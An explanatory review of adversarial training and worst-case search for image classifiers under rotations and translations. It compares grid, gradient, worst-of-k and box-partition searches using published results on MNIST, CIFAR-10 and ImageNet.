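# Adversarial training against rotations, translations and other spatial transformations

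## Background: spatial transformations, worst cases and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". A spatial transformation rotates, shifts, scales or warps the picture's content without otherwise changing its colours. A small rotation does not change the label a person would give, but it often changes the label from a classifier, even one with high accuracy on ordinary test images. Errors are most common when someone deliberately picks the rotation most likely to cause them. Adversarial training is the standard remedy. During training, a search procedure looks for the worst allowed version of each picture, and the network learns from that version. Researchers first developed the method for tiny changes to pixel values, then applied it to rotations and shifts. Most of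 the core experiments on spatial transformations date from 2015 to 2021.

### Losses, adversarial examples and pixel budgets

An image is a list $x$ of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), its correct label is $y$, and the network's adjustable weights are $w$. The network assigns a probability to every possible label, and a loss function $L(w,x,y)$ turns those probabilities into a number that is small when the correct label gets most of the probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts $w$ step by step to lower the average loss over the training images.

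A low average leaves room for bad surprises close to any given image. An adversarial example for $x$ is a second image $x'$ that looks similar to $x$ and yet gets a different label from the classifier. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, the central early study of rotations and shifts, point out that nobody has a rigorous definition of "looks similar", since it would have to capture human perception. Most researchers settled on a stand-in: $x'$ counts as similar if $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, where

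$$\|r\|_p=\Big(\sum_j |r_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}\quad (1\le p<\infty),\qquad \|r\|_\infty=\max_j |r_j| .$$

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A change whose norm stays within a limit $\varepsilon$, called the budget, is an Lp-bounded perturbation. Budgets tend to be small. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses 8/255 for L-infinity and 128/255 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) gives 1/10 to 3/10 as the common range for L-infinity on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 handwritten digits.

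### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations the adversary may choose from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the network fixed and finds the perturbation in $S$ with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this highest loss small on average. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation in $S$ fools the network on that image.

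That guarantee depends on finding the real maximum. The loss, as a function of the perturbation, can have many separate peaks, and a search that stops on a low one reports a loss that is too small. Training then prepares the network for a weaker opponent than the one it may meet. In pixel space the difficulty turned out to be mild, and the usual inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

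$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w,x^{t},y))\big).$$

At each step, PGD changes every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed set. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to within the budget of its original value. For example, if a pixel starts at 100/255, the budget is 8/255 and the step is 3/255, three upward steps would bring the pixel to 109/255, so the projection sets it to 108/255. When the search ends, the training procedure updates $w$ on the perturbed image as it would on any training example. The next time the image comes up, the weights have changed, so the search runs again.

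This formulation is still in use. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) starts from the same maximization under an Lp budget, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes adversarial training as the dominant defence framework.

### What a one-pixel shift does to the pixel distance

The min-max formula does not require $S$ to be an Lp ball. Mądry and colleagues used one in their experiments and suggested richer notions of similarity as a direction for later work. Shifts need a separate set, as a small calculation shows.

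In a 32 by 32 picture whose left half is black and right half is white, the pixel values in each row across the boundary between the halves are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right and filling the gap at the far left with black changes these values to 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. One pixel per row has gone from 1 to 0, so the L-infinity distance between the two pictures is 1, which is the largest possible on this scale and about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Across 32 rows and three colour channels, 96 values change by 1, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{96}\approx 9.8$, roughly 20 times the budget of 128/255.

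Raising the L-infinity budget to 1 would allow the shifted edge, but it would also allow every other image, including pictures of something else. The pixel distance of a shift depends mostly on how sharp the edges in the picture are, so the same one-pixel shift barely changes the pixel values in a photograph of clear sky.

The two black-and-white pictures look the same, or nearly so, to a person. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this as their motivating example in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, and Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested the intuition with 30 people in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*. Participants saw pairs of 256 by 256 patches side by side, knowing that one of the two might be shifted. They judged pairs with a one-pixel shift to be the same in 80.7% of responses, compared with 93.3% for identical pairs. With a two-pixel shift, this fell to 56.0%.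 "Imperceptible" is therefore about right for a one-pixel shift at that resolution, but not for shifts much larger than that.

Research on spatial robustness requires transformations to preserve the correct label, but they need not be invisible. Anyone can see that a picture has turned by 30 degrees. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, therefore aim for invariance to transformations that do not affect how a human would label the image. According to *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024), people can be expected to tolerate rotations, translations and scalings because these leave the structure of a scene intact. The limits of this tolerance depend on the task. A handwritten 6 turned by 180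 degrees is a 9, so choosing the range of allowed rotations requires a judgement about labels as well as geometry.

### Rotating, shifting and warping an image

Engstrom and colleagues describe a combined rotation and translation with three parameters: an angle $\theta$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. With the centre of the image as the origin, the content at position $(u,v)$ moves to $(u',v')$, where

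$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v.$$

The transformation rotates the image first and then shifts it. For a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre, with $\theta=30°$ and a shift of 3 pixels to the right, the new position is $(8.66+3,\;5)=(11.66,\;5)$. Three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, determine where every point moves, however large the image is, whereas a pixel perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is defined by 3,072 numbers.

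The position 11.66 falls between two pixels, which is where interpolation comes in. Software usually works backwards: for each pixel of the output it computes the point $(u,v)$ in the input from which the content should come, and reads off a value there. Bilinear interpolation takes that value from the four surrounding pixels, giving the nearer ones more weight:

$$x'_i=\sum_{q\in N(u,v)} x_q\,\big(1-|u-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v-v_q|\big),$$

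where $N(u,v)$ is the set of the four neighbours and $(u_q,v_q)$ is the position of neighbour $q$. Say the reading point lies a quarter of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and halfway between the upper and lower pixels. The two left neighbours then get weights of 0.375 each and the two right ones 0.125 each. If the left pair is black and the right pair white, the output pixel is 0.25, a dark grey that neither pair contained. Shifting the black-and-white picture by half a pixel would likewise produce a column of mid-grey along the edge. On a real pixel grid, then, spatial transformations do touch the colours slightly, as a mild blur.

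Bilinear interpolation also makes it possible to compute how the loss responds to a small change in angle or shift, because its output varies continuously with the reading point. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) worked out these derivatives in *Spatial Transformer Networks* for a network component that learns to crop or straighten its own input. They use sub-gradients where a reading point crosses a pixel position, because the slope jumps there. Engstrom and colleagues reused the component for attacks that run projected gradient ascent on $(\delta u,\delta v,\theta)$ instead of on the pixel values, a procedure known as spatial PGD.

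Rotating a square picture inside a square frame also pushes some content out of view and leaves empty wedges at the corners. PyTorch's warping routine, *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, can fill these with zeros (black), a continuation of the border values, or a reflection of the image across its border. Engstrom and colleagues fill with black by default and examine mirrored padding separately. They also test a "black canvas" version, which adds a black margin around the image before transforming it so that no content leaves the frame. If a classifier mislabels a rotated dog, the cause might be the angle, an ear cut off by the frame, or the black corners, and only a comparison of paddings can separate these.

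Rotations and shifts move the whole picture rigidly, whereas a flow field gives every output pixel its own displacement vector, which points to the place in the input where the pixel's value is read. A translation is a constant field, and a rotation is a field whose vectors grow in proportion to the distance from the centre. For a 32 by 32 image, a flow field has 2,048 parameters, compared with three for a rotation combined with a shift. Such a field could scramble the picture, so attacks that use flow fields need to limit how far pixels move or how unevenly neighbouring pixels move. Alaifari and colleagues, for instance, measure a warp by the length of its longest displacement vector.

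### Three accuracies and a grid of 775 points

For the spatial version of adversarial training, let $S$ be a transformation set, meaning the range of transformations the adversary may choose from, and let $T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta)$ be the transformed image. The problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{(\delta u,\delta v,\theta)\in S} L\big(w,\,T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

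Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. The shift limit is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that they use at 299 by 299 pixels.

With only three parameters, one can try every point on a grid that covers the whole set. The standard grid has 5 equally spaced values for each shift direction and 31 equally spaced angles, which makes $5\times5\times31=775$ transformed copies of every test image. For the 3-pixel limit, the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles run from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2. This kind of grid search is not feasible for pixel perturbations.

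Natural accuracy is the share of untransformed test images that the classifier labels correctly. Random accuracy is the share it labels correctly when each image receives one transformation drawn at random from the set. Grid accuracy is the share of test images for which it labels all 775 versions correctly. The grid includes the untransformed image, so grid accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy. However, grid accuracy can overstate the true worst-case accuracy, because a harmful transformation may lie between grid points.

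Random accuracy can be much higher than grid accuracy, depending on how the errors are spread over the images. A classifier that fails on 5% of all transformed images has a random accuracy of about 95%. If all the failures are on the same 5% of images, which it gets wrong at every angle and shift, its grid accuracy is also about 95%. If it instead fails on about 39 of the 775 transformations of each image, its grid accuracy is zero. A test with one random transformation per image cannot distinguish these two cases.

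### Averaging over transformations or taking the worst

Data augmentation, the older way to prepare a network for rotated pictures, trains it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the training images. This replaces the inner maximum in the formula with an average over $S$. Suppose an image has ten possible transformations, nine with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 4.6. The average is 0.55 and the maximum is 4.6. Augmentation draws the worst transformation about once in ten visits to the image and otherwise trains on versions the network already handles. Adversarial training, if its inner search works, picks the worst transformation every time until another one has a higher loss.

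The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes attacks, which depend on the model's current weaknesses, from augmentation, which uses no information about the model. A low worst-case loss over a set of transformations implies a low average loss over the same set, but not the reverse. Neither guarantees a low loss outside the set, so training on rotations of up to 30 degrees does not guarantee a low loss at 40 degrees.

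Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that adversarial training can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy too much. They propose requiring robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them. For rotations and shifts, a simple procedure called worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random transformations of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Yang and colleagues observe that $k=1$ is plain random augmentation, and that the procedure comes closer to an exhaustive search as $k$ grows.

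## Exhaustive and gradient searches for the worst rotation and translation

The inner search for the worst transformation limits how well adversarial training works. Researchers have mostly compared such searches on trained classifiers, where the weights stay fixed and several searches can run on the same images.

### The smallest transformation that changes a label

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how far an image must be transformed before the classifier changes its label, rather than searching a fixed range of rotations for the worst one. This requires a distance that covers shifts, rotations and scalings together. Adding pixels to degrees makes little sense. The L2 distance between the original and transformed images is also unsuitable, because it stops growing once a digit has moved so far that it no longer overlaps its old position.

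Fawzi and Frossard therefore measure along the way. They go from the original to the transformed image in tiny steps, add up the L2 changes of all the steps, and take the shortest route. For a rotation from 0 to $\theta$, the length is

$$\int_0^{\theta}\Big\|\frac{\partial I_t}{\partial t}\Big\|_2\,dt,$$

where $I_t$ is the image rotated by $t$. The invariance score of a classifier on an image is the length of the shortest route to a label change, divided by the L2 norm of the image. Averaging over many images gives the classifier's overall score, and a higher score means a more robust classifier.

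The Manitest search lays a grid over the possible transformations, with a spacing of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for the scale factor. It works outwards from the untransformed image with fast marching, a relative of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. At each step it takes the nearest unvisited grid point, applies that transformation to the image and runs the classifier, stopping as soon as the label changes. Because it visits points in order of distance, the first transformation that changes the label is the smallest on the grid that does so, apart from errors in the estimated distances. The work grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but Fawzi and Frossard accept this because they intend the method for no more than about six.

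On MNIST, a small convolutional network and a classifier built on scattering transforms had almost the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8% respectively, but their scores for translations were 1.7 and 2.1. Scattering transforms are fixed filters designed to be stable under deformation. On CIFAR-10, the smallest transformations that changed a three-layer network's predicted label were hardly visible on images with average or below-average scores. That network misclassified 22.7% of ordinary test images, so it was weak by later standards.

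Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the outward exploration with a gradient method called ManiFool. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the current label minus its score for a rival label, so that the label changes once $f$ drops below zero. ManiFool then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ with respect to the pixels. Moving against it is the quickest way to the rival label, but it would change the pixels in ways that no rotation or shift can.
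2. Project the gradient onto the tangent space, which contains the directions in which the image moves under very small transformations: $u=-(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\nabla f(x)$. Each column of the matrix $J$ is the change in the pixels per unit of one parameter, so for a rotation with a shift, $u$ consists of three numbers.
3. Map the step back to the set of transformed images. This set is curved, and a straight step would leave it. ManiFool uses a matrix exponential to turn $u$ into an actual rotation and shift, and applies that to the image.
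4. Check the label. If it is still the same, start again from the new image.

Kanbak and colleagues also choose the length of each step by a line search and add a fraction of the previous step as momentum, because in practice this made the search less likely to get stuck. With more than two classes, ManiFool runs against each of the most probable rival labels and keeps the shortest result. The two methods competed on 1,000 MNIST images and one two-layer convolutional network, without a GPU:

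| Transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and translation | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and translation | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

Both methods look for a minimum, so on the same network a higher score means a less successful search. ManiFool's scores are 9% higher than the other method's for translations and 1% higher for all three transformations combined. With three or four parameters, ManiFool is roughly six to ten times faster, which made it feasible to test ImageNet networks. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the scores rose with depth within each family of networks, but ResNet-18 scored lower than the shallower VGG-16.

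Going by these numbers, gradient search seems to work quite well for rotations and shifts, but the test was lenient. ManiFool can keep going until the label changes, however large the angle becomes, so taking an indirect path only makes its score somewhat worse. An attack with a fixed range fails outright if it climbs in the wrong direction. Engstrom and colleagues also questioned how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum on harder images, because of what they had found about the shape of the loss.

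### Ten random draws against 200 gradient steps

Adversarial training depends on finding transformations that fool the classifier. Engstrom and colleagues searched for them among rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10%. They tested a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of these standard models was trained on rotated images, although the usual training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which act like small shifts.

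The gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 steps of spatial PGD, each 1% of the parameter range. The table compares it with worst-of-10 and the 775-point grid:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Random accuracy | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| After gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| After worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
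| Grid accuracy | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the grid search lowers the model's accuracy to 2.80%, while 200 gradient steps lower it only to 62.69%. A single random transformation lowers accuracy slightly more than the gradient search does, and on ImageNet the two are about equal. The gradient search starts from a random transformation but may not improve on it, because fixed-size steps can overshoot a narrow peak in the loss. The two figures also come from separate random draws.

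The gradient search also requires the most information of the three, because it uses the network's weights. Each of its 200 steps takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Worst-of-10 takes ten forward passes and requires only the outputs, so an outsider with access to a web service could run it.

Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy is 66.17% with shifts alone and 24.71% with rotations alone. On MNIST, shifts alone fool the network on about 10% of the images and rotations alone on about 29%, but the two together fool it on 74%. Shifts alone and rotations alone therefore account for at most about 39% of the images, so at least a third of the test images fool the network only when they are both rotated and shifted.

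The failures are also spread unevenly over the images. If every CIFAR-10 image failed independently on 39% of its transformations, $0.6093^{10}$, or 0.7%, of the images would survive ten random draws. In fact 20.13% survive, so the classifier is far harder to fool on some images than on others. Engstrom and colleagues counted the grid points that fool the classifier for each image and found that most images have only a few, while a significant fraction fail on a fifth of the grid or more.

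### Why the gradient search stops at the wrong angle

To see what was going wrong, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images over all angles and left-right shifts. The plots for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have many separate peaks, most of them low. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. With pixel perturbations, by contrast, searches from different starting points tend to reach peaks with similar losses, so it hardly matters which peak a search ends on.

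They also took 50 ImageNet images and marked every angle at which the classifier gets each one wrong. These angles do not form a single continuous range for each image. For example, a classifier may be wrong at 8 degrees, right at 12 and wrong again at 20.

A made-up example shows what this does to a gradient search. Take one image and rotations only, and suppose the loss depends on the angle as follows (all the numbers are invented, and straight lines join them):

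| Angle | −30° | −20° | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 22° | 24° | 26° | 28° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose the classifier gets the image wrong only between 22 and 26 degrees. A gradient search that starts at 3 degrees follows the rising loss to 10 degrees and stops there. The loss is then 0.6, so the correct label still has a probability of 55% and the attack fails. The search reaches the highest peak only if it starts between 20 and 30 degrees, which a random start does one time in six. At least one of ten random angles falls between 22 and 26 degrees about half the time, since $1-(56/60)^{10}\approx 0.5$. A grid with a spacing of 2 degrees always includes an angle in that range. Grid search is therefore the strongest attack and gradient search the weakest, as in the real experiment.

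Restarting gradient ascent from several points would help. But ten restarts of 200 steps require 2,000 gradient computations, while the full grid needs only 775 forward passes, so with three parameters it makes sense to run the grid instead.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the peaks are such an obstacle because the problem has few dimensions. Intuitively, a search gets stuck only where every direction leads down. A single angle has only two directions, and low peaks are common, but they should be much rarer with 3,072 pixel values. ManiFool's gap to the grid search was smallest with four parameters, which fits this explanation, but the kind of transformation changed along with the number of parameters, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

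The size of the range may matter just as much. A one-pixel shift of a sharp edge changes the image by many times the usual L2 budget, and a 30-degree rotation changes it far more. The loss can rise and fall several times over such a large range, which is much less likely within a budget of 8/255. Running the gradient search over only a fraction of a degree and a fraction of a pixel would help separate the two explanations.

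### Cropped content and black corners

Lost content or black corners in a rotated picture, rather than the angle, could confuse the classifier. To test whether lost content was responsible, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested new models on the "black canvas" images, which have an extra margin. Grid accuracy was 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, the latter about half the standard model's grid accuracy without the margin. Lost content therefore cannot be the main cause.

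It may still play a part for translations on CIFAR-10, where grid accuracy under translations alone rises from 66.17% to 83.38% with the margin. Under rotations alone, grid accuracy falls from 24.71% to 12.44%.

Black corners are not the main cause either. When mirrored content fills the gaps, the standard CIFAR-10 model has a grid accuracy of 5.37%, compared with 8.08% with black filling in the same test. The 8.08% differs from the 2.80% in the main comparison, although the natural accuracy is 92.62% in both. Yang and colleagues measured 9.52% for their own standard network, averaged over five training runs. It seems safest to read all of these as "below 10%" and not rely on the exact figure.

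*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) avoids both lost content and empty corners by testing with cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the picture on one side comes back in on the other. The classifiers are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. When an adversary could pick the worst of 169 shifts, none larger than 6 pixels in either direction, two ordinary models lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy in relative terms. Two versions redesigned to respond consistently to shifts lost 2% or less. Cyclic shifts put a seam inside the picture, but the redesigned models' small losses suggest that the seam does not make the images unreadable.

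### How much a grid can miss

Grid accuracy is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues checked how loose this bound is by enlarging the grid from 775 points to 7,500, with 10 values for each shift direction and 75 angles. They tested networks trained with worst-of-10, which have more accuracy left to lose than standard ones. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. Across three training methods and three datasets, the drop was between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points. The larger grid found few additional failures, though an even finer one could find more.

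The grid search already reduces the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 2.80%, so a finer search could lower it only slightly. A finer search could matter more on ImageNet, where the five shift values are 12 pixels apart. The grid skips every shift in between, so the true worst-case accuracy could be well below 31.42%.

A search over rotations can be exhaustive if the software copies whole pixels without blending them. Pixel coordinates are whole numbers, so a range of rotations can then produce only a finite number of different images. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that computes all the possible transformed versions of an image in advance and runs the classifier on each. Its twelve tests included rotation, brightness and contrast. The tool found thousands of violations across fifteen systems, including five commercial image-recognition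 services and four self-driving models. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of versions, so this approach suits single transformations better than combinations.

### Dividing the range into boxes

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, which searches for the transformation with the lowest margin without using gradients or a full grid. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin means the classifier is wrong.

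GeoRobust relies on the margin being Lipschitz continuous, which means that, for some number $K$, moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $Kd$. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at the centre of a range of angles that extends 2 degrees either way, and $K$ is 0.1 per degree. Then no angle in that range can have a margin below 0.3, and if the search has already found a margin of −1 elsewhere, it can ignore the range. In practice $K$ is unknown, so GeoRobust keeps the boxes of parameters that would be the most promising for some value of $K$, cuts them into thirds and evaluates the new centres.

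If the margin is Lipschitz continuous, the search converges to the true minimum. With $n$ parameters, its distance from that minimum after $t$ rounds is below $K(t+1)^{-1/n}$. For four parameters, halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds, so the bound shrinks slowly, although the search often does well much sooner.

Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a natural accuracy of 74%, allowing rotations up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. GeoRobust and a large grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, and random sampling reduced it to 49%. For shifts alone, GeoRobust reduced it to 57% and the grid search to 59%. Random sampling was never more than three points behind GeoRobust. GeoRobust took between 2.4 and 4.5 seconds per image, depending on the number of parameters.

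The gradient result has also held up in a recent study outside image classification. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tested a system that works out an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A neural network marks the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver computes the position from them. The adversary may roll the camera by up to 30 degrees, and an error of more than 1,000 metres counts as a failure. On 100 images, with reflected content filling the gaps left by rotation, a newer gradient attack called APGD did no better than random sampling. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles.

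When Theau and Ducoffe let the adversary change the contrast as well, the gradient attack did worse than random sampling. This suggests that low dimension was not the only problem, since a second parameter should then have helped, although two parameters is still very few. With rolls up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median error found by APGD levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

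They attribute the gradient attack's failure to local peaks. To rule out another cause, they checked that the differentiable solver used to compute gradients gives roughly the same positions as the standard one, with median errors of 6.8% and 5.9%. But local peaks may be only part of the explanation in this system. The network proposes several candidate runways, and the system keeps the one with the highest confidence. The position error can jump when the system switches to a different candidate, and the gradient just before the switch doesn't reflect that jump.

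## Training comparisons: random augmentation against worst-of-k

Searching a 775-point grid is practical for testing a finished network once, but takes too much computation to repeat for every image at every pass through the training data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained networks with the worst-of-10 search, which takes much less computation, and compared them with networks trained on random rotations and shifts.

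### One training step and what it costs

For every image in a batch, worst-of-$k$ training goes through four steps:

1. Draw $k$ combinations of angle and shift uniformly at random from the transformation set, and apply each one to the original image.
2. Run the $k$ copies through the network with its current weights and compute their losses.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the rest.
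4. Compute the gradient of that copy's loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

Worst-of-$k$ training needs a backward pass only for the copy with the highest loss, since the gradient of a maximum is the gradient of its largest term. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *MaxUp* that this takes less computation than averaging the loss over all $k$ copies, which needs $k$ backward passes.

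Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image, while worst-of-10 takes ten forward passes and one backward pass. If both kinds of pass take equal time, worst-of-10 takes 5.5 times as long (11 passes instead of 2). Engstrom and colleagues give a factor of roughly six. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports that a related method, which takes about as long as worst-of-10, took 5.6 to 6.0 times the standard training time on three networks. A full grid search would need 776 passes instead of 2, so a one-day training run would take more than a year.

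Ten random draws approximate the grid search poorly on any single visit to an image, but they make training on failures more likely. Suppose the network gets an image wrong under 10% of the allowed transformations. Random augmentation trains on one of these failures in 10% of visits, and worst-of-10 does so in about $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If only 1% of the transformations cause errors, the figures are 1% and roughly 10%. Worst-of-10 therefore finds failures less often as the network improves, but still several times as often as random augmentation does.

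### Natural, random and grid accuracy after training

For augmentation and worst-of-10, Engstrom and colleagues drew rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10%. They tested these networks and the standard ones on the same range:

| | Training | Natural accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| | Augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
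| | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| | Augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| | Augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On MNIST, random augmentation alone nearly solves the problem. On CIFAR-10, it raises grid accuracy by 56 points over standard training, while worst-of-10 training raises it by 66. Testing on random transformations would hardly distinguish the two methods on CIFAR-10, because their accuracies on that test differ by only 1.4 points.

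The results are quite different on ImageNet, where augmentation raises grid accuracy by 1.5 points and worst-of-10 raises it by 21. Augmentation does make the network more consistent, but it also lowers natural accuracy, so grid accuracy barely rises. Of the images that each network classifies correctly when upright, 41% are still classified correctly across the full grid after standard training, 50% after augmentation and 69% after worst-of-10.

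### The ten points that augmentation cost on ImageNet

Random augmentation lowered natural accuracy on ImageNet from 75.96% to 65.96%, while worst-of-10, which trains on harder images from the same range of transformations, did not lower it. A single unlucky run is unlikely to be the cause, because the drop was about the same when Engstrom and colleagues augmented from a wider range, and it was nine points in their "black canvas" version, where no content leaves the frame. They don't explain the drop, so the explanation that follows is conjecture.

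One candidate is the random cropping in the standard recipes. When Engstrom and colleagues switched off only this cropping, natural accuracy on ImageNet fell to 70.81% and grid accuracy fell to 16.52%, about half the standard network's grid accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the changes were smaller, to 90.34% and 1.86%. They do not make clear whether the random rotations and shifts were added to the usual crops or replaced them. The results under shifts alone suggest that they replaced the crops, at least for ImageNet. There the augmented network has a grid accuracy of 45.72%, almost the same as the no-crop network's 45.17%, whereas the standard network reaches 60.42% and the worst-of-10 network 61.18%. Training on random shifts would be unlikely to make a network worse at handling shifts unless something else had been removed from the recipe. The rows may also come from different training code, since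 Engstrom and colleagues describe a network from the tensorpack library but published ImageNet code for PyTorch.

Another possible explanation is that upright pictures are rare in the augmented network's training. A uniform draw almost never gives zero rotation and zero shift, so the network trains almost entirely on tilted pictures with black edges. Consistent with this, its random accuracy is 2.6 points higher than its natural accuracy. But worst-of-10 training rarely uses upright pictures either, and the ImageNet network trained that way still does best on them.

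Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, blame random augmentation itself, because different versions of one image can pull the weights in opposite directions and make the network forget what it learned from the earlier version. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees, trained it further at another angle, then retested it at 45 degrees. Accuracy was 98.5% when the two angles differed by 10 degrees, 92.1% at 30 degrees and 53.2% at 60 degrees. As the angles moved apart, the share of weights on which the gradients disagreed in sign rose from 26% to 34%. However, they trained on one angle after another, whereas augmentation mixes all angles in every batch. Augmentation also did not reduce the natural accuracy of Engstrom's MNIST network.

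The last idea concerns what worst-of-$k$ adds. Gong and colleagues proved a result for small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are $m$ independent draws of the noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le m} L(x+z_i)\Big]=L(x)+c\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2+O(\sigma^2),$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. For the average over the draws, the middle term vanishes, because to first order a step uphill raises the loss by as much as the opposite step lowers it. Training on the maximum therefore also penalises steep losses, which may help on ordinary test images. Gong and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on the worst of four copies, using an augmentation called CutMix that pastes patches from other pictures into the image. Natural accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 79.83% to 80.26% for a ResNet-101. Gains of this size cannot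 account for a ten-point difference, and a 30-degree rotation is not small noise. The missing crops fit the numbers best, and retraining the augmented network with crops switched on would settle it.

### Worst-case selection on other datasets

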